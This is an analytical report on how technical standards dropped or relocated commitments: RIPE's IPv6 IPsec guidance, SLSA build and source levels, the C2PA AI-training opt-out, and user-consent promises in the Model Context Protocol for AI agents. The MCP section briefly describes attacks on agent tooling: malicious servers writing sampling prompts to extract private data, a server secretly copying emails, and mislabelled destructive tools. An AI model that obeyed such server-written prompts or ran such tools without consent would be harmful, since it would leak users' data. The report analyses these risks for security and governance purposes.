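By February 2012, Käo and colleagues had given way on most devices, and their draft from that month kept IPsec mandatory only for business-class versions of the routers that connect small offices to the internet. The draft listed IPsec as optional for mobile devices but, in a leftover from the old rules, told buyers to require compliance with RFC 4294, which made IPsec a MUST, so a manufacturer could not have known which instruction to follow.

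The edition that RIPE published in June 2012 omitted both passages. RIPE's guidance had kept the requirement for only about six months after the IETF dropped it, while its authors worked on the replacement. In a presentation early that year, Käo and colleagues said that two large buyers, the European Commission and the German government, were waiting for the new text.

The 2012 edition has a section on the change, which gives the IETF's old and new keywords and reports that the "most vocal constituents" on RIPE's list had favoured making IPsec optional. The section acknowledges that this is weaker than the IETF's SHOULD, whereas RIPE's earlier guidance had asked for more than the standard did. The edition includes a line that organisations using IPsec, or expecting to, can paste into the mandatory part of a tender.

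The current edition, from 2021, still lists IPsec as optional for most equipment and still supplies the line, now without AH. It also loosens the link through OSPFv3 by letting routers secure OSPFv3 messages with a newer method that doesn't need IPsec.

Adding that line protects a buyer only if the buyer is willing to reject products that don't comply. In November 2012 a network engineer wrote that his organisation might have to make basic IPv6 support optional in a tender, but would at least have sent vendors a signal. Roesen (2012), in *RIPE 554, availability of required IPv6 features*, replied that vendors had learned to ignore mandatory IPv6 requirements because buyers ended up making them optional. He asked whether "mandatory" meant that the organisation would pay twice as much for compliant equipment, or buy nothing if no vendor could supply it.

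## Software supply chains: when a security level keeps its number and loses requirements

RIPE's guidance let buyers of IPv6 equipment name each feature they wanted in a tender. Software buyers can instead ask for a security level, a number that stands for a list of requirements in someone else's standard. In 2023 the project behind SLSA, a standard for protecting software from tampering, shortened the list for level 3 but kept the number. It explained most of the change openly, but a badge reading "SLSA 3" looks the same under either list.

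### A signed record of how a program was made

Programmers write source code, and a computer *builds* it into the package that customers install. Attackers can interfere at either stage or afterwards. At SolarWinds, intruders took over the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where customers downloaded the software. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed either attack.

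Software *provenance* is a record of how a program was built and from what source. (C2PA, the subject of the next section, is a provenance standard for media.) A well-protected record works like this:

1. The build platform fetches the source code, builds the package and computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the package.
2. The platform writes a record containing the hash, its own identity and the inputs it used, such as the address of the source code.
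3. It signs the record with a secret key that the developer's build instructions cannot reach.
4. The customer, or a program acting for the customer, checks the signature, recomputes the hash and compares the source and platform with the expected ones.

If nobody carries out step 4, the record stops very few attacks.

SLSA (pronounced "salsa") stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It released version 0.1 of the standard in June 2021 and version 1.0, the first stable version, on 19 April 2023.

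### What each level required

SLSA's *Requirements* for version 0.1 covered both source code and building, while *Producing artifacts*, which contains the binding rules of version 1.0, covers only building. In both versions, each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Version 0.1: source code | Version 0.1: building and provenance | Version 1.0: Build level |
|---|---|---|---|
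| 1 | Version control recommended | A scripted build; provenance available to customers | A consistent build process; provenance, which may be unsigned |
| 2 | Version control, which records every change | A build service, which also generates the provenance; customers can authenticate it | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance |
| 3 | Two-step verification for at least one person behind each change; history kept for 18 months | Build instructions from version control; a fresh, isolated environment for each build; provenance that the service's users cannot falsify | Isolated builds; provenance that the platform's users cannot easily forge |
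| 4 | Review of every change by two trusted people; history kept indefinitely | No network access during the build; no user-set options; a complete list of dependencies; strict limits on administrators' access | No such level |

Isolated builds survived the revision. Build Level 3 still requires a platform to stop one build from influencing another or reading the signing key. The other changes fall into several groups:

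- The project deferred all the source requirements, the rest of level 4 and the "common" requirements, which limited access to every system involved.
- It removed the rules that a script must define the build and that build instructions must come from version control.
- It moved the detailed contents of the provenance record into a separate format, and turned the subject of the common requirements into a list of questions for people assessing a build platform.
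- It added instructions for checking provenance, which version 0.1 had told suppliers to produce without telling customers how to verify it.

### What the project said about the cuts

SLSA described the new version as "more stable and better defined than v0.1, but less ambitious", listed the requirements it had deferred, and explained why. Under the old scheme, a company that had secured its builds got no credit for a higher level until its source code met that level too. The project therefore divided the standard into *tracks*, each with its own levels, and released only the Build track. It expected the deferred requirements to change in ways that would force early adopters to redo their work, and thought a small, stable standard was more valuable in the meantime.

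Readers of version 0.1 also had some warning. Its requirements page described the standard as an alpha whose definitions could change, "particularly SLSA 3-4".

Lock (2022), in *1.0 proposal and next steps*, had suggested leaving level 4 out of the first stable release but keeping it visible somewhere on the website, so that people who knew the old levels "aren't surprised to see level 4 go missing". The project kept the old version online and listed many of the deferred rules on a page of future plans. Lock also thought that setting level 4 aside would let the group postpone a proposal to drop source integrity, but the release omitted both level 4 and source integrity.

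The explanation is less clear about the rule that build instructions must come from version control. When SLSA (2023) published a release candidate in February, it listed the removal of this "build as code" rule among the only substantive differences in the requirements for producing software. Two months later, the official account put the removal under "minor changes" and described the rule as redundant. It also called the rule "config as code", so a reader searching for the old name would have missed the entry.

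### What a "SLSA 3" badge tells a buyer

Suppose a hospital buys appointment software whose supplier advertises "SLSA 3" without naming a version, and the hospital checks the provenance of each release. Whether the badge helps depends on the attack:

- **Someone replaces the package on the download site.** The hash no longer matches the signed record, so the hospital can detect the change under either version.
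- **A thief steals a developer's password and adds code that copies patient records.** Under version 0.1, the thief should also have needed the developer's second login factor, and the change would have stayed in the history for at least 18 months. Version 1.0 requires neither protection. The platform can build the altered code correctly and sign an accurate record of having done so.
- **A developer with a grudge adds the same code.** Level 3 doesn't prevent this under either version, because only level 4 required a second person to review each change.

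If the badge refers to version 1.0, the hospital can conclude that the supplier used a hardened platform and that tampering with the build or the finished package would be difficult. It may also learn which source the platform used. It cannot conclude that anyone reviewed the code or that the supplier's developers use two-step verification. The level also does not cover the outside packages the software depends on, the quality of the code or the honesty of the supplier.

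A supplier that earned its badge under version 0.1 could have stopped requiring two-step verification after April 2023 and still met level 3 of the new standard, and the hospital would have seen no difference.

Version 1.0 calls the level "SLSA Build Level 3", which at least shows that it concerns building. Shorter names persisted even within the project. In June 2023, Google engineers announced a "SLSA 3 Builder" on SLSA's blog, although their text specified the Build track. Similar headlines had appeared there in 2022, under the old standard. A build tool cannot ensure that developers log in securely or that a repository keeps its history, so people were already using "SLSA 3" to mean only the build requirements of level 3. Version 1.0 partly brought the standard into line with that usage.

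This doesn't help buyers who look up the older definition. In April 2024, a year after the release, Mark Lodato, who had announced version 1.0, filed an issue in SLSA's tracker titled "Google preferring v0.1 instead of v1.0". A buyer who followed such a search result to v0.1 could believe a supplier had source protections that its badge no longer covered.

Some suppliers avoid the ambiguity by showing which list of requirements they mean. *SLSA*, a guide from the Linux company SUSE, claims that the company's build service meets "SLSA4", including two-person review, and links to the version 0.1 requirements. Because the link identifies the version, a buyer can still find out what SUSE claims, although the current Build track has no level 4. *SLSA compliance*, from the security company Fluid Attacks, likewise goes through the old requirements one by one and explains how the company meets them.

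### The source requirements return

The project restored source requirements in November 2025 with version 1.2, which added a separate Source Track (SLSA, 2025). For the two years and seven months before that, the current version of the standard had none.

Earlier that year, SLSA (2025) had given a more specific reason for one of the omissions. Its members had deferred two-person review because they couldn't agree on whether to include it. They took it up again after a revision of their list of threats persuaded them that it was the strongest defence against many unauthorised changes to source code. They made it the highest source level to accommodate projects whose only maintainer has nobody to ask for a review.

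SLSA's *Source* sets out the new rules, which differ from the old ones in both directions:

| Protection | Version 0.1 (2021) | Source Track, version 1.2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Level 2 | Source Level 1 |
| Preserved history | 18 months at level 3, indefinitely at level 4 | Source Level 2, with no 18-month limit |
| Tamper-resistant record of how each change was made | An organisation vouches that it met the rules | Source Level 2; the system issues the record as the change happens |
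| Two-step verification | Level 3 | No requirement; systems SHOULD link activity to authenticated identities |
| Two-person review | Level 4 | Source Level 4 |

The new track requires stronger evidence. At the higher levels, a supplier can no longer just vouch for its own practices, because the system that stores the code must record which controls were in force when each change was made. If the supplier switches a control off, it has to start a new period of continuous enforcement and cannot claim the earlier one. The exception for deleting history now covers only legal and privacy compliance.

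SLSA has not, however, restored the requirement for two-step verification. Its current working draft lets each organisation choose its identification technology and supports contributors who use pseudonyms. Supporting pseudonyms is a good reason not to require legal names, but pseudonymous developers can still use two-step verification.

The list of changes does not show this loss. SLSA's *What's new* compares version 1.2 with version 1.1, which had no source requirements, so the whole track appears as an addition. In its account of version 1.0, SLSA had reported the old rules as deferred and warned that they might not form the basis of a future track. Neither account identifies how the protection removed in 2023 differs from the one that returned in 2025. A second announcement of the new version makes the omission harder to notice, because it describes the track as covering the old source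 requirements in "a much more complete and thorough way" (SLSA, 2025).

A buyer who wants something close to the old level 3 would now have to ask for Build Level 3 and Source Level 2, and write two-step verification into the contract separately.

### What happened to level 4

The project never restored level 4 as a whole. Two-person review and long-term retention of history returned in the Source Track, but the strictest build rules did not. When version 1.0 came out, the project had "plans for Build Level 4". In version 1.2, SLSA's *Future directions* still lists several old rules that "may or may not" become part of such a level. They include *hermetic* builds, which run without network access and declare every input in advance, and *reproducible* builds, which give an identical package each time. The list leaves out level 4's ban on user-set options.

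The plan for Build Level 4 may be disappearing too. In the current working draft, the *Future directions* page no longer mentions the level, but a longer copy of the draft still does. The longer copy's list of changes doesn't include a decision to abandon it. Everything in the draft is marked as subject to change, so the difference could be due to unfinished editing.

Parts of level 4 may return under other names. The draft would let an assessor attest, as a separate property, that at least two independent platforms had reproduced a package. That is stricter than the 0.1 rule, which let suppliers go without reproducible builds if they gave a justification. SLSA is also developing a Dependency Track, under which a company would record the outside packages it takes in and, at the highest level, block ways to bypass the checks. This would serve some of the same purposes as a hermetic build.

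Version 0.1's introductory material promised that at level 4 "insider threats are ruled out". The level never justified that promise, because two dishonest colleagues could have approved each other's changes. The Source Track claims only that two-person review makes malicious changes harder to introduce.

### Did the narrower standard do more good?

The strongest case for the cuts is hermetic builds, which require substantial changes to the build platform and to each program that uses it. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half the participants found practices of this kind difficult. Another level 4 requirement had never been finished. It said systems must meet "some TBD baseline security standard" (TBD means "to be determined"). Version 1.0 replaces it with another vague requirement, that everyone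 follow industry security practices at every level, not just level 4.

Difficulty is a weaker reason for removing the source rules at levels 2 and 3. According to the 0.1 requirements, the most popular version control systems already met the definition. Even two-person review was, in the project's words, "one of the first controls enterprises enable", though small projects struggled with it. Once the project had separate tracks, a supplier's source code could no longer hold back its Build level. The project could have published the old source rules as a provisional track in 2023. But the rules changed considerably before they returned, so its concern about making early adopters redo work was reasonable.

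It is hard to tell how much the cuts increased adoption. Within a month of the release, GitHub had begun a public test that let developers publish JavaScript packages with Build Level 2 provenance through npm, the main library of such packages. But npm's support was already on its way in February, before version 1.0 was final. Survey participants also found it complex to make provenance available, which version 1.0 requires even at level 1.

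A standard that more suppliers can meet probably prevents more tampering than a complete one that few attempt, provided buyers don't mistake one for the other. The project has promised to raise the major version number for changes that are not backwards compatible, without specifying whether loosening a requirement counts. The change would be compatible for suppliers, since any that met the stricter rule would also meet the looser one, but buyers relying on the stricter rule would lose a protection.

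## Content Credentials: the AI-training opt-out that moved to another standard

SLSA removed its source-code rules in 2023 and later restored most of them itself. In January 2024, Content Credentials, a standard for recording where photos, videos and other media come from, removed a way for creators to refuse the use of their work in AI training, and it never restored it. Within weeks, another group republished the opt-out as a draft, with almost the same content but new labels. Software finds the opt-out by its label, so a program that looks only for the old label will miss the new version.

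### A signed record inside a photo

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, released the first version of the standard in December 2021. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, builds the record from three parts:

- An *assertion* is a labelled statement about the file, such as which camera took the picture or that someone cropped it. One assertion contains a hash of the image, which reveals later changes.
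- A *claim* lists the assertions. The camera or editing program signs the claim with a secret key.
- A *manifest* bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature, usually inside the file itself.

Software uses the label to identify the kind of statement and who defined it. C2PA's labels begin with "c2pa.", while a company that defines its own assertion begins the label with its internet domain.

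Version 1.3, from April 2023, included an assertion called "Training and Data Mining". It had four standard entries:

- **c2pa.data_mining** covers extracting text or data from the file to look for patterns.
- **c2pa.ai_inference** covers giving the file to a trained model to get a result.
- **c2pa.ai_generative_training** covers training a model that could produce derivative works.
- **c2pa.ai_training** covers training other models, such as those that recognise objects.

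For each entry the creator could choose "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained", which means that permission depends on conditions. In simplified form, a photographer's choices might look like this:

```
c2pa.training-mining
    c2pa.ai_training:              allowed
    c2pa.ai_generative_training:   notAllowed
    c2pa.data_mining:              constrained ("Email me first")
```

C2PA's only firm instruction to AI developers about these values was to treat "constrained" as "notAllowed" unless they had more information. It didn't require them to look for the assertion or obey it. Any legal force had to come from elsewhere, mainly European copyright law, which lets companies mine published works unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form.

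### The removal in version 2.0

C2PA announced the removal in the version history for 2.0, which contains the line 'Removed the "Training & Data Mining" assertion'. It attributed the removal to a "philosophical change", after which the specification referred only to hardware and software as actors and no longer to people or organisations. C2PA did not mention there that anyone else would maintain the opt-out, so a reader could reasonably conclude that C2PA had abandoned it.

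Eric Scouten, an engineer at Adobe, gave a fuller explanation to a group of identity specialists that February (*C2PA and Identity*, 2024). He told them that version 1.4 had grown to 217 pages and that C2PA wanted a smaller standard. Version 2.0 therefore kept only what a machine can attest. A camera can record when it took a picture, but not whether its owner objects to AI training. People could still make such statements through assertions that other groups defined.

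This division is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the version history didn't say where the opt-out had moved. The dates offer little support for the suspicion that the omission was meant to serve the C2PA steering committee members that train AI models. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Google joined the committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September, all after version 2.0 came out. Adobe and Microsoft were already involved, but Adobe staff also led the effort to republish the opt-out.

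That effort became the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which first met on 20 February 2024. Scouten, its leader, presented the group publicly the next day and listed the opt-out among the deleted assertions the group would take up.

### The question on the mailing list

Readers of version 2.0 had already noticed that the opt-out was missing. On 22 February, Giulia Marangoni of AIE, the Italian publishers' association, raised the issue on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list for the group developing a different opt-out, the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep). Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who had designed C2PA's opt-out, had been arguing that the industry should settle on C2PA. Marangoni objected that it didn't meet the requirements of European law. She added that version 2.0 seemed to have dropped the opt-out anyway, and asked where the new way to express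 it was.

Rosenthol replied four days later and defended C2PA as the technology several countries had chosen for stating whether a file may be used in training. He didn't mention that the current version could no longer do this on its own.

Laurent Le Meur of EDRLab, an organisation that works on digital reading, repeated the question on 1 March. He warned that omitting the opt-out from the specification "could let people think that C2PA is not interested" in it. Rosenthol (2024) apologised the same day. He explained that the assertion had moved to a new group, linked to that group's draft, and wrote that "everything remains the same technically".

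Le Meur (2024) replied with two corrections taken from the document's text. It was still a draft from a group that "builds upon C2PA", and its labels were new. Because the CAWG was not part of C2PA, it couldn't use the "c2pa." prefix and had replaced it with "cawg." throughout.

Rosenthol was right about the structure. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) has the same four entries and three values. It even copies a mistake, since both texts call one field "constraints_info" in the explanation and "constraint_info" in the technical definition. They also share a joke example of a constraint, which permits mining the file only on days whose names end in "y".

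C2PA defined generative training by whether the model could produce "derivative assets", while the CAWG's text refers to a model that could "generate assets". The change could matter legally, because an AI developer might argue that its model's images don't derive from any one photograph, and the new wording weakens that argument.

### What software finds in old and new files

A program that checks for an opt-out searches the manifest for a particular label. Unless its programmers have allowed for both names, it will miss half the cases:

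| Software looks for | File with the old "c2pa." labels | File with the new "cawg." labels |
|---|---|---|
| c2pa.training-mining | Finds the opt-out | Finds nothing |
| cawg.training-mining | Finds nothing | Finds the opt-out |
| Both | Finds the opt-out | Finds the opt-out |

If the program finds nothing, this shouldn't trigger an error, because the signature is valid and the image is intact. The file looks like one whose creator never expressed a preference. Under an opt-out system, a crawler would normally treat that as permission.

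The four entries inside the assertion were renamed too, so updating only the outer label doesn't solve the problem. Software could open "cawg.training-mining", look for "c2pa.ai_generative_training" and again find nothing. Both specifications allow custom entries, so an unfamiliar entry name isn't an error either.

The old labels won't disappear on their own either. Nobody can edit an assertion after signing it, and C2PA designed manifests to remain valid indefinitely. A photographer who opted out in 2023 can issue a new version of the picture with the new label, but copies already on other websites keep the old one. The simplest remedy is for software to check for both labels, which should take little work because the structure is the same. In its notice to programmers, the CAWG tells them to "pay special attention to label names" but doesn't ask them to keep recognising the old ones.

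Other projects had already built on those names. IPTC (2023), the press industry body that maintains metadata standards for news photos, had drafted its own opt-out with values matched to C2PA's labels. The World Privacy Forum notes that a research prototype for an opt-out registry also used the assertion from version 1.3. In August 2025, nineteen months after version 2.0, a photographer on Adobe's user forum still asked the company to support "c2pa.ai_training" (*Marking your photos as not to be used for AI training*, 2025).

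The official open-source toolkit has since switched to the new labels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for programmers, *Writing assertions and actions*, notes under "Changes from earlier releases" that the old labels were replaced and gives the former name beside the new one, which C2PA's version history did not do.

### Who has to implement two specifications

A company that wants its camera or editing program to write an opt-out now needs C2PA's specification for the manifest and the CAWG's for the assertion. An AI developer that wants to respect opt-outs needs both to read them. A company that implements only C2PA's can still identify AI-generated images and trace edits, so it may have little commercial reason to implement the CAWG's too.

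In earlier versions, the signer of a claim made every statement in it, including the opt-out. Version 2.0 divides assertions into "created" ones, which the signer vouches for, and "gathered" ones, which the signer only passes on. The toolkit's guide recommends the "gathered" category for anything a person types in, and reports that the training assertion commonly goes there. An AI developer can therefore tell that nobody has altered the opt-out since signing, but not who asked for it.

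Fixing this requires a third specification, the CAWG's identity assertion, which lets a photographer sign the opt-out under her own name. If a program supports all three specifications, the result would be stronger than anything version 1.3 offered.

An AI developer that moves a promise from its safety framework to another of its own pages still controls both documents, whereas C2PA gave up control over the opt-out. But the opt-out's successor must stay compatible with C2PA's current version. In March 2025 the CAWG joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), and according to DIF's *Creator Assertions* page, participants must be members.

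### Why names left the standard too

Version 2.0 also removed the ways of naming the people behind a file. Until then, a program could add an assertion called CreativeWork with the name of a photographer or publisher. The signature showed that the program had written the name and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the named person had agreed to it. Anyone with suitable software could have credited a fake picture to a real journalist, and Scouten said C2PA had already marked the assertion as outdated because of this weakness.

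The CAWG's replacement works differently:

1. The photographer obtains a digital credential, for instance from her employer or from a service that has checked her identity documents.
2. She uses it to sign a list of assertions, which must include the hash of the image.
3. Software checks her signature separately from that of the camera or editing program.

If someone copies a creator's signature into another picture, the hash no longer matches. The check also depends on who issued the credential, since anyone can make one. The toolkit therefore trusts only the identity-verification services on an approved list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*.

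In this case the move eventually produced a better protection. The CAWG approved the first version of its *Identity Assertion* (2024) on 9 September, eight months after C2PA removed the old form.

The other reason was privacy. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, reports that C2PA wanted to avoid exposing creators who could be in danger, and to separate information about how a file was made from information about who made it. C2PA also warned, in a study of possible harms, that governments could issue signing certificates to all citizens and use them to persecute journalists. Under the new arrangement, a company can adopt the core standard without building anything that handles names.

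The Forum considers the problem unsolved, since identity remains among the most pressing privacy issues and the CAWG is now responsible for it. The new assertion is optional, and later software can delete it. But the Forum notes that standards writers can't control how companies use their standards. A platform could still require people to give their names to publish, and a government could order it to do so.

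C2PA removed the training opt-out because it no longer wanted statements that only a person can make. Neither of the earlier reasons applies, since the opt-out doesn't have to name anyone and nobody had suggested that it was insecure.

### Does anyone use the opt-out?

The assertion has remained stable under its new owner. The CAWG's draft of version 1.1, from July 2024, kept the "cawg." labels, and the toolkit's current guide gives the same entries and values. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt Out Best Practices* (2025) recommends the assertion to publishers for signed images and video. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) show that Adobe's online inspection tool can display it.

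Hardly any news publisher has followed the recommendation. IPTC scans news sites every month, and its *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* page reports the new label on one site out of 502, which is IPTC's own. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, the scan looks only for the new label, so it would miss files with the older one. It also checks only one main photo per article and doesn't cover independent artists.

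The relocation probably isn't the main cause. TDMRep was never relocated, yet only nine of the sites had its central file. About 38% used robots.txt, a plain text file that covers a whole site, to tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay away. Statements inside an image also tend to be lost when it is published. IPTC's *About Metawatch* found in September 2026 that 89.3% of news images carried no embedded metadata, often because websites strip it when they resize pictures.

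There is little public evidence that AI developers look for the assertion when they collect training data. Several of them add C2PA manifests to the images their models produce, so they have the expertise to read one.

In January 2026 the European Commission was consulting on which opt-outs AI developers should recognise, and its survey included "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM stands for text and data mining). C2PA (2026) publicly clarified that its specification contains no such assertion and that the technology is out of scope. It added that third parties can extend the standard, but didn't name the CAWG or mention that C2PA itself had published the assertion until version 1.4. Two years after Le Meur's warning, people still couldn't learn from C2PA's announcements where the opt-out had gone.

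The core standard still covers AI output, but it leaves objections about training data to another group. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes an "ai-disclosure" assertion for media that AI has created or modified. This assertion fits the rule adopted in 2024, because a program can record for itself that it generated an image.

IPTC reports that the Commission's consultation is meant to produce a list of generally agreed opt-outs. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry website, argues against mandating opt-out mechanisms and in favour of international standards. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission from October, that there is still no agreed standard and that developers don't respect existing tools. If the final list names C2PA but omits the CAWG, a developer who looks up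 the current C2PA specification will find no opt-out in it.

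## The Model Context Protocol: user consent in a standard for AI agents

Anthropic, the AI company that created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), handed the entire standard to another group in December 2025, whereas C2PA handed over only one part of its standard. MCP is a common format that lets AI systems use outside tools such as calendars, databases and email accounts. Its first version, from November 2024, contained several promises that people would decide what these systems share and do. Most of these promises have the same wording in the latest version, from July 2026, but one about a feature called sampling seems to have been removed before the feature itself was.

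### How an assistant uses a tool

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move her dentist appointment. In MCP's terms, the assistant is the *host*, and it contains a connector called a *client*. The program that gives the assistant access to her calendar is the *server*.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server's list includes "move_event", with a description.
2. The AI model chooses that tool and fills in the new date and time.
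3. The assistant shows her the proposed change and asks whether to go ahead.
4. If she agrees, the client sends the call. The server moves the appointment and returns the result to the model.

Step 3 happens entirely inside the assistant. The message in step 4 contains the tool's name and the new time, but MCP defines no field in it for her answer, so the server can't determine whether anyone asked her.

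*Sampling* works in the other direction, with the server requesting text from the assistant's model. The calendar server might request a summary of a busy month, for example. This way, the server's owner doesn't need an account with an AI company, and the assistant keeps control of which model is used. But the server also writes the prompt, and a malicious server could try to use it to extract private information. MCP therefore calls for a person to approve these requests too.

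MCP spread quickly. OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025, and Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026.

### The promises from 2024 to 2026

MCP names its versions by date: 5 November 2024, 26 March 2025, 18 June 2025, 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026. Each version has its own web address, and all but the first have a list of key changes. The general promises are on an overview page, which is Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) in the first version and Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) a year later. Separate pages cover tools and sampling.

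| Commitment | November 2024 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Does the list of changes mention a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users consent to all data access and operations (overview) | must | must | must | No difference to mention |
| A person can refuse any tool call (tools page) | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | No difference to mention |
| Users approve every sampling request (overview) | must | must | Missing from the June 2026 draft | Only that sampling is due for removal |

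Under the first commitment, the Model Context Protocol overview has two narrower clauses. Hosts must obtain explicit consent before they expose a user's data to a server, and again before they invoke any tool. Both clauses appear in the first version and in the June 2026 draft. Bucknall and colleagues quote the general clause from the version published in July.

The promise about refusing tool calls has been just as stable. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) repeats the wording of the first tools page (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

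MCP also gained a protection. The March 2025 version introduced annotations, labels that let a server describe a tool as "read-only" or "destructive". A dishonest server could label a tool that deletes files "read-only", but the Model Context Protocol (2025) list of changes for March announced the labels without mentioning a warning. By November 2025, the overview warned developers to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server, and the current tools page makes this a MUST requirement.

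### A "must" in lower case

The overview uses the IETF's requirement keywords, which have their defined meanings only in capitals, but its consent clauses use a lower-case "must". A capitalized keyword appears a few lines later, in the statement that implementers SHOULD build "robust consent and authorization flows".

The scope of the consent requirement is also uncertain. The overview calls for consent before *any* tool runs, while a list on the tools page says clients SHOULD ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations". An assistant that checks the weather without asking would break the first rule but not the second. The tools page leaves developers to decide what counts as sensitive.

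There are good reasons for some flexibility. People who have to approve every weather lookup will soon approve everything without reading it, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask.

The maintainers give a different reason for caution: MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". That is true, since the messages are the same whether or not the assistant asked its user for consent. But it doesn't explain why the consent rules are in lower case, because the rule that clients distrust a server's labels has a capitalised MUST, and no message can prove that a client followed it either.

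New extensions can also change what consent means in practice while the overview stays the same. One lets a tool display buttons and forms inside the assistant. Anything a user sets off there goes through the same consent process as a direct tool call, according to the project's release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A draft extension for transferring files has a looser rule. The host gets the user's approval before it sends a file, but when no user is present, approval depends on "agent policy", its developers explain in a 10 November 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. The overview has no such exception. The extension is optional and still experimental, though the developers expect to finish it by the end of the year.

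### What approval can't prevent

The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent. Bucknall and colleagues object that this approach leaves safety and privacy to the developers who build on MCP and to their users. The consent clause also requires users to "understand" all data access and operations, but a developer who asks for consent can't guarantee that users understand what they are agreeing to.

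Even a careful user can approve something harmful. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions and then began secretly copying emails to an outside address. A user who checked each message's recipient and text before approving it could have missed this, because the server added the extra copy itself.

In April 2026 the company OX Security reported another weakness. When an assistant starts a server on the user's own computer, MCP's official software passes the start-up command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the assistant's settings can therefore run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed assistants to start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy and that the assistant's developer has to protect them. The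 fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author adapted it. Bucknall and colleagues expect such changes to become harder as MCP grows.

### Sampling loses its promise first

The July 2026 version marks sampling as deprecated, meaning it still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. Van Gent (2026) argued for the change in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* on the grounds that few clients had ever supported sampling, partly because it was hard to build. He listed human approval among the difficulties. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) illustrates this, since the user approves the request, the tool calls, the follow-up request and the final answer in a comparison of the weather in two cities.

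The sampling page still has its own commitment that there SHOULD always be a person able to deny a request. Refusing has also become simpler because the server no longer waits for a reply. If the user declines, the client can leave the original call unfinished.

Until November 2025, the overview went further and included the principle that "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests" (LLMs, or large language models, are AI systems that generate text). The June 2026 draft omits this principle and no longer lists sampling as a feature. The editors probably saw no reason to introduce newcomers to a feature that was being phased out. But neither Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) nor Van Gent's list of planned edits to the documentation mentions the principle. The list of key changes does link to a full comparison of the two versions, where readers could find any deleted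 lines.

Developers who rely on sampling get much more notice. According to a comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, there was no formal policy on removing features before 2026. Deprecated features now stay for at least twelve months, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest removal date for most of them. Sampling can be removed in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Under the new six-monthly schedule, that would be the version planned for 28 September 2027.

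If the final overview matches the draft, the promise about the feature was dropped without notice, even though the feature itself got a year's notice. The policy covers only features, whose removal would break developers' software.

It is less clear whether users lose much. Van Gent argues that removing sampling improves security, because sampling lets servers manipulate the assistant's model and extract data. He is probably right about that risk. But the official toolkit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, tells developers to have their servers call an AI company directly, using the developers' own accounts. The calendar server could then send her appointments to a company its developer chose, and she would have no prompt to inspect or refuse. The overview forbids *hosts* to pass data on without consent, but it has no matching clause for servers.

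### Several versions at once

Publishing a new version doesn't update the software that people already use. Until July 2026, a client and server agreed on a version in an opening exchange called a handshake. Now the client includes the version in every request. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error, and the client can try another. Clients can also check in advance which versions a server supports.

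Suppose the calendar server supports only the November 2025 version. An up-to-date assistant that still supports that version can fall back to it, and the two will then work under the older rules. The user would normally not know this had happened.

This makes little difference for consent to tool calls, because the wording hasn't changed, but other protections have changed. The first version had no general framework for logging in to servers. The June 2025 version required clients to use a safeguard that stops malicious servers from obtaining login tokens meant for others, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) list of changes. From July 2026, clients also had to check which login service had sent a response, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Software that conforms to an older version may lack these protections.

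Newer versions of a standard can also keep an insecure method. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of one method clients use to register with servers. The study found at least one flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested, and some of the flaws let attackers intercept login codes. MCP moved to a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one for compatibility. MCP deprecated the old method in July 2026, but that method still works.

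The older text is more protective on sampling. Van Gent notes that software will keep access to sampling if it agrees on an older version, even after a newer version removes the feature. Someone who reads the latest version in 2028 might therefore find no mention of sampling, or of refusing it, while her assistant still offers it to an old server.

### Who may change the text

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Bucknall and colleagues found that the move left control of MCP's text with the same kind of small, appointed group, and compared its rules with the IETF's:

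| | IETF | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the text | Working groups, by rough consensus, with final approval from the IESG | Six core maintainers, with two lead maintainers holding ultimate authority |
| Who chooses the leaders | Mostly a committee of ten contributors drawn at random | Existing leaders, by invitation |
| How long they serve | Mostly two-year terms | Lead maintainers serve for life |
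| How contributors can remove them | Twenty eligible contributors can petition for a recall, which needs a three-quarters majority | No procedure |

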